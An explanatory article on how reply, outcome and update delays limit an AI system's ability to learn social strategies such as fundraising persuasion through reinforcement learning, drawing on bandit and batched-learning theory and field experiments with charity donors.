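# How feedback delays limit an AI system's ability to learn social strategies from real interactions

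## The learning loop and where its time goes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers have used this method to build programs that play chess, prove theorems and write software. It could also teach an AI system social strategies. A social strategy is a way of acting towards people, over one exchange or many, that the system chooses for its effect on what they believe, decide or do. Persuading a voter and haggling over a price both require one.

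An AI system that practices on people has to wait for them, which it doesn't have to do when it practices on chess positions. People answer when it suits them, and the result that matters may come long after the answer. Researchers and commentators disagree about how much this slows learning. One view in online debates about AI persuasion is that reinforcement learning could improve the skill but the feedback loop is pretty long, and that superhuman persuasion will arrive well after superhuman mathematics. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes has argued instead that persuasion is comparatively easy to train. Much of the disagreement is about how long one pass through the loop takes and how many passes a learner needs.

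### Trial and error, step by step

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard setup, in which an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The reward is the number that training is designed to increase. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in a given state. A language model's policy is encoded in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the model writes. At the smallest scale, each word or word fragment is an action and the text so far is the state, though developers usually score complete responses.

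Suppose a charity has a language model write to past donors. The state is the charity's records on a donor plus the correspondence so far, and the action is the next message. The reward could be 1 if the donor gives and 0 if not. A donor who writes back usually does so within hours. A gift, if there is one, comes within about 30 days, and after a year the charity can see whether the donor has renewed.

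The update turns these results into a changed policy. In its simplest form the calculation runs message by message:

change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × (direction that makes this message more likely)

Most messages bring no gift, so one that does gets a higher reward than average, and the weights shift towards writing such messages. A message that brings nothing gets slightly less than the average, and the weights shift slightly away from it. Over thousands of messages, these small shifts add up to a new way of writing to donors, and nobody has to work out why it succeeds.

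The charity has to wait because it cannot fill in the formula's middle term until it knows the reward. Failures take longer to establish than successes. The charity can record a gift made on day 2 that same day, but a donor who has not given by day 10 may still give on day 20, so the charity can only enter a zero when the window closes.

The updated policy then writes the next messages, and their results feed the next update. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this process "inherently circular". In one round, the system acts with a fixed policy, waits for the results, and updates the policy.

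### Why chess, mathematics and code go faster

The rules of chess determine who won, so a program can play against itself and score every game without human judgment. In formal mathematics, a proof checker verifies proofs automatically. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searched for proofs, generated over 100 million proof steps by its own exploration, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. For code, a developer writes tests and a machine runs them.

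A chess program learns whether its tenth move was any good only when the game ends, but a faster computer gets through the remaining moves sooner. Faster hardware also shortens large software tasks, which can keep an AI agent busy for hours, but it doesn't shorten the wait when a donor wants a night to decide.

Reinforcement learning theory developed largely around cases where feedback is fast. Mondal and Aggarwal (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward*, point out that the usual algorithms with near-optimal guarantees assume the reward arrives immediately after the learner acts. They give advertising as a counterexample, since a customer may buy a product several days after seeing an ad. Fundraising involves a similar delay.

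### Three delays

Three delays make up the time an AI system spends learning from people. Reply delay is the time until the other person responds. Outcome delay is the time until the result that matters, such as a gift, a vote or lasting trust, can be observed. Update delay is the time it takes to change the model based on observed results and put it back in use.

The AI's replies add almost no delay. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found a median reply time of 6 seconds in a public release of about 5.2 million chatbot replies. Human reply delay depends heavily on the channel and on who is writing to whom. In *Temporal Dynamics of Treatment Receipt in a Text Message Intervention*, a physical-activity trial asked participants to confirm the messages they received. Half of the confirmations came within 33 seconds and about three quarters within five minutes. Because the trial asked for confirmations,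 these times are close to the fastest that people can reply. Ordinary chat is a little slower. Across 12.7 million reply turns in Korean messaging records, *From What to Respond to When to Respond* (2025) found that roughly 60% came within the same minute, while about 24% took longer than a minute even on a generous definition of "instant".

The best figures for email come from *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015), which studied 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users. Half of all replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, but a few very slow replies raised the mean to about 19 hours. These figures overstate a charity's prospects, because the researchers kept only pairs who had exchanged at least five replies in each direction and timed only the replies that came. Across all incoming mail, users answered about a quarter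 of messages on quiet days and less than 5% on days when around 100 arrived.

Conversations between strangers are perhaps a better guide to the delays a persuader faces. *What Happens After You Both Swipe Right* (2016) reported that on a mobile dating app, the first response came an average of 2.4 days after the opening message, although most responses came within the first few hours. The median conversation lasted 2.5 days from first message to last. If a social strategy needs several exchanges to work, the reply delay occurs several times before anyone can tell whether the strategy worked.

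The outcome delay in the donor example is fairly well documented. In *Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes*, Huck, Rasul and Shephard (2015) worked with the Bavarian State Opera, which posted 25,000 letters asking its customers to support a youth project. More than 97% of the gifts came within four weeks, and the median donor gave within one week. Some letters offered to match gifts that arrived within four weeks, which might have hurried donors, but people whose letters mentioned no deadline gave on much the same schedule.

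Responses to email arrive even faster. In *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving*, Damgaard and Gravert (2014) emailed 29,057 past donors of a Danish charity and varied the deadline from 3 to 34 days. Only 116 people (0.4%) gave, most of them in the first two or three days whatever the deadline. So 30 days is a cautious window for an email campaign, and a charity in a hurry could close it after three days, though it would miss some gifts.

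Closing the loop early misses other effects, though. In the same experiment, a reminder raised the share of people who gave by almost half but also made recipients 75% more likely to leave the mailing list. Damgaard and Gravert could not tell whether the departures eventually cost the charity more than the reminder raised. A system rewarded only for the first gift would learn to send the reminder either way. To find out whether that was wise, the charity has to wait for renewals, which stretches the delay to a year.

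### Rounds per year

If each round must finish before the next begins, the number of rounds in a year follows from simple division:

rounds per year = hours in a year / (outcome delay + update delay)

A year has 8,760 hours. Five hours is a realistic fast figure for the update delay, since the coding-tool company Cursor has reported retraining and releasing a model about that often. Reply delay has no separate term because the reply either arrives during the wait for the outcome or is the outcome. The table also gives results for an instant update and a week-long one.

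| What the system waits for | Outcome delay | Instant update | Five-hour update | One-week update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | 15 minutes | 35,040 | about 1,670 | 52 |
| Email reply | 1 day | 365 | 302 | 46 |
| Gift, short window | 3 days | 122 | 114 | 37 |
| Gift, full window | 30 days | 12.2 | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Renewal | 1 year | 1 | just under 1 | 0.98 |

If the feedback comes from a survey, which might ask readers 15 minutes after a message whether they mean to give, the update takes up 95% of the round, so halving the update time nearly doubles the number of rounds. If the feedback is a gift after 30 days, the update takes less than 1% of the round, and eliminating it would only raise the number of rounds from 12.1 to 12.2 a year. Faster updates would also do little to speed up learning from renewals. With a five-hour update, the numbers of rounds in the top and bottom rows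 differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which is the reason to look for a faster signal to stand in for the slow outcome.

### Adapting without an update

A language model can change its behaviour towards a person without any change to its weights. If a donor replies that she has just lost her job, the model can drop the request for money in its next message. Only the reply delay limits how quickly it can adjust in this way, and in a live chat that delay may be seconds.

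When the model adapts within a conversation, it uses a skill it already learned in training. The conversation doesn't change its weights, so the next donor meets the same policy. The charity could store notes from past conversations for the model to read later, which would carry over some information without retraining. But a note that gentle reminders work is only as good as the evidence behind it, and if that evidence consists of gifts and renewals, whoever writes the note has to wait for them too. Adaptation within a conversation therefore avoids the update delay but not the outcome delay.

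### Rounds and interactions

Delay limits how many rounds the system can complete, but not how many people it writes to in each round, which depends mostly on the length of the mailing list. An AI can write to a million donors as easily as to one, and all their 30-day windows run at the same time, so twelve rounds a year could mean anywhere from twelve messages to twelve million.

Learning to fundraise takes many interactions because successes are rare. M+R's *Benchmark Yourself* (2025), a benchmarking tool for non-profits, gives a response rate to fundraising emails of 0.05%, or one gift for every 2,000 messages. The Danish donors responded at a higher rate of 0.4%. Even at that rate, a charity needs about 72,000 recipients for each version of a message to distinguish a 0.4% response rate from 0.5%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. At M+R's rate, detecting the same 25% relative improvement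 takes around 575,000 recipients for each version.

The supply of people is also limited. About 2% of the recipients in the Danish email experiment unsubscribed, five times as many as donated, so each round leaves fewer people for the system to practise on later.

With many interactions, it is possible to measure precisely how well the current strategies work. *Do Thank-You Calls Increase Charitable Giving?* (Samek and Longfield, 2019) reports a case with an enormous number of interactions but hardly any rounds. Between 2011 and 2017, 67 American public television stations and a national non-profit took part in three experiments with nearly 600,000 donors. Callers thanked a random selection of new donors by telephone, and the researchers tracked who gave again. About 30% did within the next year, whether or not anyone had called them, and the sample was large enough to show that any effect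 of a call was within one percentage point of zero. Professional fundraisers had predicted that the calls would raise renewals by about 80%. Their guesses were no better than the general public's, which suggests that people learn little from years of contact with donors if they never compare the outcomes.

Over that period the researchers tried only one new script, in late 2016, and it made no difference either. Even with a year's wait for renewal results, they could have run perhaps half a dozen rounds, so the delay was not the only reason they tried so few scripts. But more calls under the original script could not have shown how donors would respond to the new one.

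A learner can avoid some of this waiting by trying many strategies at once. A charity, for example, could have tested ten scripts in 2011 and kept the best. But the learner needs successive rounds when the next thing worth trying depends on how the last one turned out. This happens when it improves a strategy in small steps, or when a new opening message draws replies that no earlier policy had to handle.

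A charity could also overlap its rounds by sending a new batch of messages every day and updating the model daily on whatever gifts have come in. This would give 365 updates a year instead of 12, but each update would have complete results only for messages at least 30 days old. The full results of a message sent on 1 January cannot influence anything the model writes before 31 January, and the full results of a message sent on 31 January come in at the start of March. Daily updates do not shorten this cycle, so only about 12 cycles can follow one another in a year, however many donors are on the list.

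## What delay costs in theory

Whether twelve learning cycles a year is too few depends on what the system has to find out. Mathematicians have a standard model for such questions, called the bandit problem after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In it, a learner repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The charity's options might be ten ways of writing to a donor. Each message is one choice, and a gift is the payoff.

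Theorists score a learner by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with having used the best option from the start. Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner can only find out which options are bad by trying them. Over T choices among K options with immediate feedback, the unavoidable amount is of order √(K × T). To detect that an option falls short of the best one by a gap g, a learner has to try it roughly 1/g² times. Each trial loses g, so ruling out K such options loses about K/g. If the learner never detects the gap, it loses at most g × T. A learner detects large gaps quickly and loses little to tiny ones, so the loss is largest when the two amounts are equal. That happens at g = √(K/T), where the loss is √(K × T). Four times as many choices only double the regret, so the loss per choice shrinks as the learner goes on.

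### Adding to regret or multiplying it

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay adds a fixed amount to regret if each option's chance of success stays the same, but multiplies regret if payoffs may change arbitrarily over time. The paper derives these results by wrapping any method designed for immediate feedback in a procedure that handles the delay.

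When payoffs are stable, the charity can keep a pile of returned results for each version of its message. When the method selects version A, the charity takes the next result from A's pile. If the pile is empty, it keeps sending A until a result comes back. A result from last month's message is as useful as one from today's, because A's chance of success has not changed. The method therefore learns exactly as it would without a delay. The only waste is the surplus messages. For each version, their total cannot exceed the largest number of results outstanding at one time, however many years the charity goes on writing.

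Ten versions could in principle mean ten such surpluses. Later work ruled out that multiplication, and the cost is now known to be about one delay's worth of choices for any number of options, as Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026) recount in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*. The paper proves the same for messages that share features such as length or tone, where a result for one message also gives information about the others. The exception is when the delay depends on the outcome, as in fundraising, where refusals take longer to establish than gifts. The worst-case cost for messages with shared features then grows with the square root of the number of features, so sixteen features would make it about four times as large.

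The piles stop working if payoffs can change, since a result from January only shows what worked in January. For this case Joulani and colleagues ran many copies of the method side by side. Each copy sends one message and waits for the result before it sends another, and the charity starts a new copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting. No copy ever has to act without its latest result. But the copies share nothing, and each sends only a small part of the messages. With d results outstanding there are d + 1 copies, each making T/(d + 1) choices, and their regrets add up to

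(d + 1) × √(K × T/(d + 1)) = √(d + 1) × √(K × T)

A better method can reduce this problem but can't remove it. If payoffs stay fixed for exactly the length of the delay and then change, by the time the learner finds out which option was best, a different one may be best.

### Delay counted in messages

In these formulas, the delay d is the number of choices the learner makes before it sees the result of the first. A charity that sends 1,000 messages a day and waits 30 days for each result has 30,000 results outstanding at any time after the first 30 days. At 10,000 messages a day, it would have 300,000. Writing to more people at once therefore increases d, even if donors answer as quickly as before.

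Delay does modest harm when payoffs are stable. Suppose the charity's messages have an average response rate of 0.4%, and its best message has a rate of 0.5%. If the charity sends 30,000 messages before the first results are complete, it will receive about 30 fewer gifts than if it had sent only the best message.

The method with many copies does far worse. It would need 30,001 copies, and in a year of 365,000 messages each copy would choose about twelve times, the same as the number of cycles in a year. With ten options, that is barely enough to try each one once.

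### Few rounds are enough if they grow

So far the learner has updated whenever a result came in. A charity that works in rounds updates only a few times, and theorists call its situation a batched bandit problem. For stable payoffs, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, proved that the lowest achievable worst-case regret with M rounds is of order

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1 − M)))

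up to logarithmic factors. With one round the exponent is 1, so regret grows as fast as the number of messages and the learner learns nothing in time to use it. As M rises the exponent falls quickly towards ½, its value with immediate feedback. For ten options and 365,000 messages, with constants and logarithms dropped, the formula gives:

| Rounds | Exponent of T | Regret | Compared with immediate feedback |
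|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | about 16,150 | 8.5 times |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 4,770 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 2,930 | 1.5 times |
| Immediate feedback | 1/2 | about 1,910 | 1 |

The formula assumes payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, so these figures are not numbers of gifts. At the Danish charity's response rate of 0.4%, the standard deviation is about 0.06, and 365,000 messages would bring in only 1,460 gifts altogether. On that scale, the regret is roughly 1,020 gifts with two rounds, 300 with three, 185 with four and 120 with immediate feedback. The formula also drops constants, so even these estimates are rough, and the last column of the table is safer to rely on.

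Four rounds do this well only if each is longer than the last. In Gao and colleagues' schedule, the first round ends after about 930 messages, the second at a running total of 28,200, the third at 155,400 and the fourth at 365,000. At the end of each round, the learner drops the options that have done clearly worse than the best one so far. After t messages, any option still in use is probably within about √(K/t) of the true best. Using it therefore loses little per message, and the next round can be longer for the same total loss. To keep the loss roughly equal across rounds, the schedule sets each running total at about 930 times the square root of the one before. Companies do something similar when they release a product to a growing share of their users.

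Choosing each round's length based on earlier results hardly helps. Gao and colleagues proved this for separate options, and *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) extends the result to options that vary along smooth scales. More rounds do help a learner that aims to do as well as possible when the gaps between options are reasonably large, rather than to guard against the worst gap. Gao and colleagues found that on the order of log T rounds are enough for that goal. Here that is about 13, close to the number of rounds the charity gets in a year.

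The formula counts messages, so it leaves out any time between rounds when none are sent. The charity would send its first 930 messages in one day and then wait a month for the results. With three such waits, the four rounds take about 455 days. If the charity keeps writing during the first wait, its first round grows from 930 messages to some 31,000, which brings back the one-off penalty of about 30,000 choices made without results.

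A charity may also be unable to choose when it updates, for example because it matches gifts to messages only when the monthly accounts close. Qiao and Wu (2026) studied this situation in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* and found that, with stable payoffs, the learner loses little as long as no round is much longer than all the earlier ones combined. Equal months meet this condition from the second month onwards. The charity loses most in the first month, because it has no evidence to guide its choices.

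If donors' tastes don't change, a 30-day delay is a minor problem. The charity sends poorly chosen messages for a month, but it can get most of the benefit of instant feedback with only a few rounds of feedback.

### If donors change

The same delay increases regret much more when payoffs may change arbitrarily. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) showed in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* that the lowest achievable regret is then of order √((K + d) × T), again up to logarithmic factors. Their method improves on the separate copies by pooling the evidence. It gives every option a probability and adjusts the probabilities as each result arrives, in steps small enough that they cannot change much during one delay.

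With 30,000 results outstanding, the formula gives a regret of about 105,000, which is 55 times the figure for immediate feedback. The method with separate copies would give 331,000, which is hardly a guarantee, because the most that can be lost over 365,000 messages, at one unit each, is 365,000.

Regret of 105,000 is about 29% of the maximum, and a longer mailing list would not lower that share. With ten times as many messages a day, T and d both grow tenfold, so the regret also grows tenfold and the share stays at 29%. The share depends almost entirely on the ratio of the wait to the total mailing period, which is why √(30 days/365 days) also gives 0.29. The charity can lower it by shortening the wait or by carrying on for more years. With immediate feedback, the share is about 0.5% and falls as the list grows.

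Tailoring messages to individual donors doesn't avoid the loss from delay either. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers settings where the best choice depends on information about each case, such as a charity's donor records. When the learner picks from a finite list of rules for matching messages to donors, the loss from delay still grows with the square root of the sum of all the delays.

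Making rounds progressively longer also becomes a mistake when payoffs change. Qiao and Wu found that regret then grows with the square root of the sum of the squared round lengths, so long rounds weigh heavily. This measure is about 247,000 for the growing four-round schedule, 182,500 for four equal rounds, and about 105,000 for twelve equal months. If the charity also sends everyone the same version within a round, regret is larger by a further factor of about √K, which raises the twelve-month figure to about 333,000. This is a reason to keep several versions in use at all times.

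### Which case people resemble

One argument in online debates about AI persuasion is that people, unlike software, adapt to new exploits. A software flaw can be exploited on every copy until somebody patches it, whereas people learn from being fooled, share their experiences and resist. If that is right, the effectiveness of a persuader's tactics changes over time, and late results would be a much greater handicap for the persuader than for a program looking for weak points in code.

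The argument is plausible, but the formula for changing payoffs describes the worst case, in which payoffs shift at the most damaging moments and by the most damaging amounts. Donors change because they get bored or read a newspaper story about pushy charities, not to thwart the learner. The harm should depend on how fast they change compared with the outcome delay. Suppose a new kind of opening line works for two weeks before donors tire of it. A charity that waits 30 days for complete results will adopt the line after it has stopped working, and will do the same with the next one. A charity that closes its window after three days can use the line for most of those two weeks. If tastes drift over several years, a month-old result is nearly as good as a fresh one, and the figures for stable payoffs are the better guide.

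People can also compare the messages they received only if those messages are similar. A mass mailing with one memorable trick is easy to recognise and warn others about. If a system writes differently to each donor, its strategies might lose their effect more slowly, although donors could still come to distrust the sender.

A learner does not need to know in advance whether payoffs will be stable or changing. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) presents a single method that, under a fixed delay, comes close to the best possible regret in either case. The method does not shorten the delay, so a learner facing a changing population must still rely on old results.

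### If donors react to the learner

All the figures for changing payoffs assume that the payoffs may change in any way except in response to what the learner does. This assumption suits weather better than people, who do respond. For example, the Danish charity's reminder drove some donors to leave the mailing list, so later messages could not reach them.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning in this situation, because it compares the learner's choices with other choices made against the same sequence of payoffs, as though different choices would not have changed later responses. If the first mailing is so manipulative that donors ignore whatever the charity sends afterwards, all ten versions fail equally from then on, so ordinary regret for those later messages is zero.

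They proposed policy regret instead, which compares the learner's results with what would have happened if it had used another option from the beginning and people had reacted to that. They proved that no method can guarantee, against opponents who never forget, that policy regret grows more slowly than the number of choices. The proof uses a simple case in which the first choice determines every later payoff. A learner that chooses wrongly can never recover, and it had no way of knowing which choice was right. In a milder case, faster feedback would not bring back a donor who took lasting offence at the first letter.

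If people's memory is limited, learning becomes possible again. The learner stays with one option for longer than people remember, so that reactions to the previous option have time to fade, and judges it by its average result over the whole stretch. For a fixed list of options, policy regret then grows in proportion to T^(2/3). But the bound also grows with the length of the memory, measured in choices. If donors still react to what the charity was sending a month ago, that memory covers 30,000 messages, and the bound guarantees nothing because it exceeds the 365,000 messages the charity sends in a year. The charity may still get good results in practice, but it would have to find that out from donors.

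### Strategies with dependent steps

Many social strategies only work as a sequence of choices, unlike the independent choices of a bandit learner. A fundraiser may first win a donor's trust and then ask for money, and asking well won't help if the donor doesn't trust them. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) drew attention to how many times a learner must deploy a new policy before it masters such a task. They called a method deployment-efficient if it needs few deployments, which correspond to rounds here, and they named dialogue agents among the systems that need such methods.

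Learning a long sequence of moves takes several rounds of feedback, as a made-up case shows. Suppose each exchange in a conversation offers ten possible moves, only one of which keeps the donor talking. A system that starts with no idea which moves work holds 30,000 conversations, a month's worth, and picks its moves at random. About 3,000 donors remain after one exchange, 300 after two, 30 after three, 3 after four and probably none after five. The system has learned the first four moves and almost nothing about the later ones. In the next round it uses those four moves and explores from there, so a strategy of twenty exchanges takes five rounds. With ten times as many donors, each round would reach only one exchange further, and the system would need four rounds instead of five.

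Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. If H is the length of the sequence, N the number of sequences the learner tries in each round, and f the number of features that describe a situation and an action, then in the worst case the number of rounds is at least of order

H / log(N × H), with the logarithm taken to base f

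The required number of rounds therefore rises almost in proportion to the length of the sequence, while adding participants has only a logarithmic effect. Huang and colleagues give the example of patients who may abandon a treatment if its early stage isn't working, which leaves doctors with too few cases to learn how to run the next stage. A charity has the same problem when donors stop replying.

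A system that always acts the same way in the same situation needs far more rounds. The minimum is on the order of f × H, because each deployment explores only about one new direction. With 10 features (f) and a sequence of 20 steps (H), that is 200 rounds instead of a few, ignoring constant factors. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so their behaviour varies within a round by default, though not necessarily in the ways they would learn most from.

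These lower bounds assume that the rewards and the probability of reaching each next situation are linear functions of the features. They also assume that the number of sequences per round is fixed beforehand and does not grow exponentially with the length of the task. Without that limit, a single huge round would be enough, since random behaviour would eventually find everything. The bounds also describe the hardest tasks of this kind, in which the learner cannot reach later situations until it has mastered the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues note that the minimum could be lower if the learner could start from a wide range of situations, or reach them all within a few steps.

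The linear assumption, at least, is not essential. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks with a finite number of situations and A possible actions, where the learner sees K sequences of H steps each. To keep regret growing only with the square root of K, a learner needs at least of order H/log_A(K) + log₂ log₂(K) rounds. The paper also gives a method that needs of order H + log₂ log₂(K) rounds. For 365,000 conversations of 20 exchanges each, with ten possible actions, the number of rounds needed is between about 8 and 24, ignoring constants. At a month per round, that is eight months to two years.

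A month per round may be too pessimistic, because the system can often tell whether an early move worked by whether the donor answered. If each exchange takes a day and every round starts new conversations, the five rounds in the made-up case last 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 days, or 60 days in total. But if the system can judge trust only by whether donors renew, the same five rounds take at least five years.

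The bounds hardly matter for short sequences. "Win trust, then ask", with ten options for each step, has 100 combinations, so 30,000 conversations would test each one 300 times in a single round. It would still be difficult to measure how well each one works, because at a response rate of 0.4%, 300 conversations produce only about one gift.

There is also some evidence that learners can do well with few rounds on tasks with many steps. Matsushima and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk, hop and run from scratch in 5 to 10 deployments, where a standard method used 100,000 or more. After each deployment, their system used the data to build a model of how the robot moves, then practised on that model before the next one. But the dynamics were stable, because simulated bodies obey fixed physical laws, so the result gives little guidance about strangers who may be getting tired of the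 system's letters.

Long sequences and changing payoffs can also occur together. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, showed that no learner can then avoid a loss from delay of order H times the square root of the total delay. The reward at stake also grows with the length of the sequence, so the share of it that the charity cannot avoid losing is again about 29%. For a learner that sees only its own results, they proved a much weaker guarantee. With 30,000 results outstanding, its limit on losses is higher than everything the charity could lose.

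### Options that nobody has listed

All the bandit results above start from a list of options, or of rules for choosing among them. A charity choosing among ten existing letters has such a list, but a language model doesn't, because it can write more letters than anyone could send and the best one may not have been written yet.

Some theoretical work allows infinitely many options, provided that similar options have similar payoffs. *Memory–Batch Trade-offs in Lipschitz Bandits* (Lyu and Huang, 2026) gives the best achievable regret in this setting as T^((D + 1)/(D + 2)), where D is the number of dimensions along which options can vary. A learner with enough memory needs only on the order of log log T rounds of feedback to reach it, so delay remains a small problem. Regret rises steeply with the number of dimensions, however. If letters differ only in one respect, such as the sum requested,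 the formula gives a regret of about 5,100 for 365,000 messages. With ten dimensions it gives about 126,000, and with twenty about 204,000, which is more than half of the maximum. Real letters differ in more than twenty ways, so a learner that explored all of them evenly would fail even if every donor replied immediately.

Practical systems avoid this by using a new message's resemblance to old ones to predict how well it will do, but delay can cause problems for this approach too. Levy and colleagues constructed a case in which the learner's prediction method makes no errors when feedback is immediate. When results arrived just one step late, the regret of any learner relying on that method's predictions grew in proportion to the number of choices. The researchers could restore a guarantee only by requiring that the predictions change little from one update to the next.

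A language model also starts out knowing a great deal about how people write to and persuade one another. It will never send most of the letters that a bandit learner would have to rule out by trial, and it can often get past the first few exchanges without training on donors. This should reduce the number of rounds it needs, perhaps by a lot. But the model may get its next idea from donors' replies to the last one. Bandit theory leaves out this benefit of a round, because it assumes that all the options are there from the start and that results only help to measure them.

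## Why late outcomes are hard to learn from

Learning from real donors is harder than in most of the theory so far, which treats a delayed result as an ordinary result that arrives later. For weeks, the charity can't distinguish a refusal from a gift that is still on its way. Once the results are complete, few are gifts, and many things besides the charity's messages influenced who gave. If a gift follows a long correspondence, the charity also has to work out which messages led to it.

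### Silence is not yet a refusal

Online advertisers have the same problem with purchases, which they call conversions. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which 35% of conversions came within the first hour and about 13% came after more than two weeks. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) uses a newer Criteo dataset in which nearly 59% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread fairly evenly over a long period.

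Collecting the returned results for each message doesn't work here, because only gifts come back. Every version of the message would appear to succeed 100% of the time unless the charity waited for the window to close.

A common shortcut for estimating a message's success rate is to divide the gifts received so far by the messages sent so far. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (Wang, Carrion and colleagues, 2022) shows that this estimate is always too low when there is a delay, because it counts recent messages before most of their gifts have arrived. The error does harm mainly because some messages bring gifts faster than others, so it understates the slower ones more. Suppose an urgent letter eventually brings gifts from 2.0% of donors and a more thoughtful one from 2.2%. By day 10, 80% of the urgent letter's gifts have arrived but only 50% of the other's. The estimates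 are then 1.6% and 1.1%, and a system that learns from them will shift towards the urgent letter. If it always compares letters at day 10, more data will make it more confident in the less effective letter.

The remedy is to count each message only in proportion to the chance that its gift would have arrived by now:

estimated gift rate = gifts so far / sum of F(age) over all messages sent

F(age) is the share of eventual gifts that arrive by the time a message reaches that age. Dividing 1.6% by 0.8 gives 2.0%, and dividing 1.1% by 0.5 gives 2.2%, so the better letter now has the higher rate.

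This requires knowing F. Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), on which much of the later work builds, estimates the chance of a conversion together with the waiting time. The two estimates then determine how to treat someone who hasn't responded. If p is the eventual gift rate, the chance that a silent donor will still give is

p × (1 − F) / (1 − p + p × (1 − F))

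For the thoughtful letter, this is 1.1% on day 10, half the donor's initial chance. The model can treat silence as a refusal once it has lasted much longer than gifts usually take, and it gives little weight to silence when it is too early to tell.

The charity can't estimate the gift rate and the delay separately, because each estimate depends on the other. To learn how long gifts take, it needs to know how many of the silent donors are just slow, which depends on the gift rate. Past campaigns may not help, since a new message can change both how many people respond and how quickly. Wang and colleagues start with a guess at the rate and the delay, and use it to compute each silent person's chance of still giving. They use those chances to re-estimate the delay, use the new delay to re-estimate the rate, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much. The Chinese retailer JD.com uses this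 method on its platform for testing ads.

*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem at the video company Kuaishou, where recent data are incomplete, and by the time they are complete they are out of date. The system learns the conversion rate from recent clicks and the delay from conversions as they arrive, however old the click. But newly arrived conversions can give a wrong estimate of the delay. If a charity sent an unusually large mailing 20 days ago, for example, many of today's gifts will have taken 20 days, even though donors are no slower than usual. The system corrects for this by estimating how many conversions to expect from each earlier period. In a live test on Kuaishou's Kwai service, it raised conversions by about 2%.

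That is a useful gain for a company that handles billions of ad requests a day, but a charity has much less data. The Danish fundraising experiment produced 116 gifts, which is very few for estimating a separate delay curve for each of several letters.

### When nobody knows which message worked

All these corrections assume that the charity can match each gift to a message. It may be unable to do so if donors pay by bank transfer without a reference or have received three different letters by the time they give. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied a learner that sees only the total reward arriving at each step, not which actions produced it.

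The method uses one option for a long stretch, so that most of the rewards arriving in that time come from that option. After a stretch with each option, it drops those that have done clearly worse, then compares the rest more finely. Between these phases, it discards the results from a period so that late rewards from one phase don't distort the next. If the learner knows the average delay, its regret is hardly higher than if every reward had been labeled with the option that produced it.

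If gifts take a week to arrive on average, the charity might have to use each letter for two months to keep gifts prompted by the previous letter from distorting the results much. Trying ten letters once each would then take 20 months, and the letter sent in December would also benefit from Christmas giving. Printing a code on each letter and sending all ten at once to randomly chosen donors would be much faster and would keep Christmas giving from favoring one letter.

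A code doesn't help when the strategy consists of several messages to the same person, and Mondal and Aggarwal point out that repetition doesn't help either. A fundraiser can resend a letter, but the donor has already read it and the relationship has changed. They solved a partial version of the problem, in which the learner sees a separate total for each kind of situation. The delay then adds a fixed amount to the guaranteed limit on regret, but that amount grows with the cube of the number of situation–action pairs. With ten situations and ten possible messages, the added amount is on the order of a million times the delay. This is only an upper limit, and a better method might do much better. They describe the fully pooled case as notoriously difficult to analyse.

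### Rare results with many causes

Even with complete, correctly matched results, the charity has to distinguish a better message from a lucky one. A standard approximation for comparing two options is

people per option ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

where p is the baseline success rate and δ is the difference to detect. The number 16 comes from accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing one that is. The table shows how many people a charity needs for each version of a message in order to detect a 10% relative improvement.

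| Outcome | Baseline rate | Improved rate | People per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 20% | 22% | 6,400 |
| Gift | 2.0% | 2.2% | about 78,000 |
| Gift, at the Danish charity's rate | 0.4% | 0.44% | about 398,000 |
| Gift, at M+R's benchmark rate | 0.05% | 0.055% | about 3.2 million |

For rare outcomes, the charity needs about 1,600 successes per version regardless of the success rate, so a lower rate means it must send more messages. With a list of 100,000 donors, it could compare fifteen versions by replies but could not compare even two by gifts.

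If the charity stops counting gifts earlier, it records even fewer of them. Vernade and colleagues proved that if a learner never sees conversions that arrive after a cut-off, its task eventually becomes as hard as one in which every success rate is multiplied by the share that arrives in time. An earlier cut-off gives the charity each answer sooner, but if half the gifts arrive before it, p and δ are both halved and the charity needs about twice as many people under the formula.

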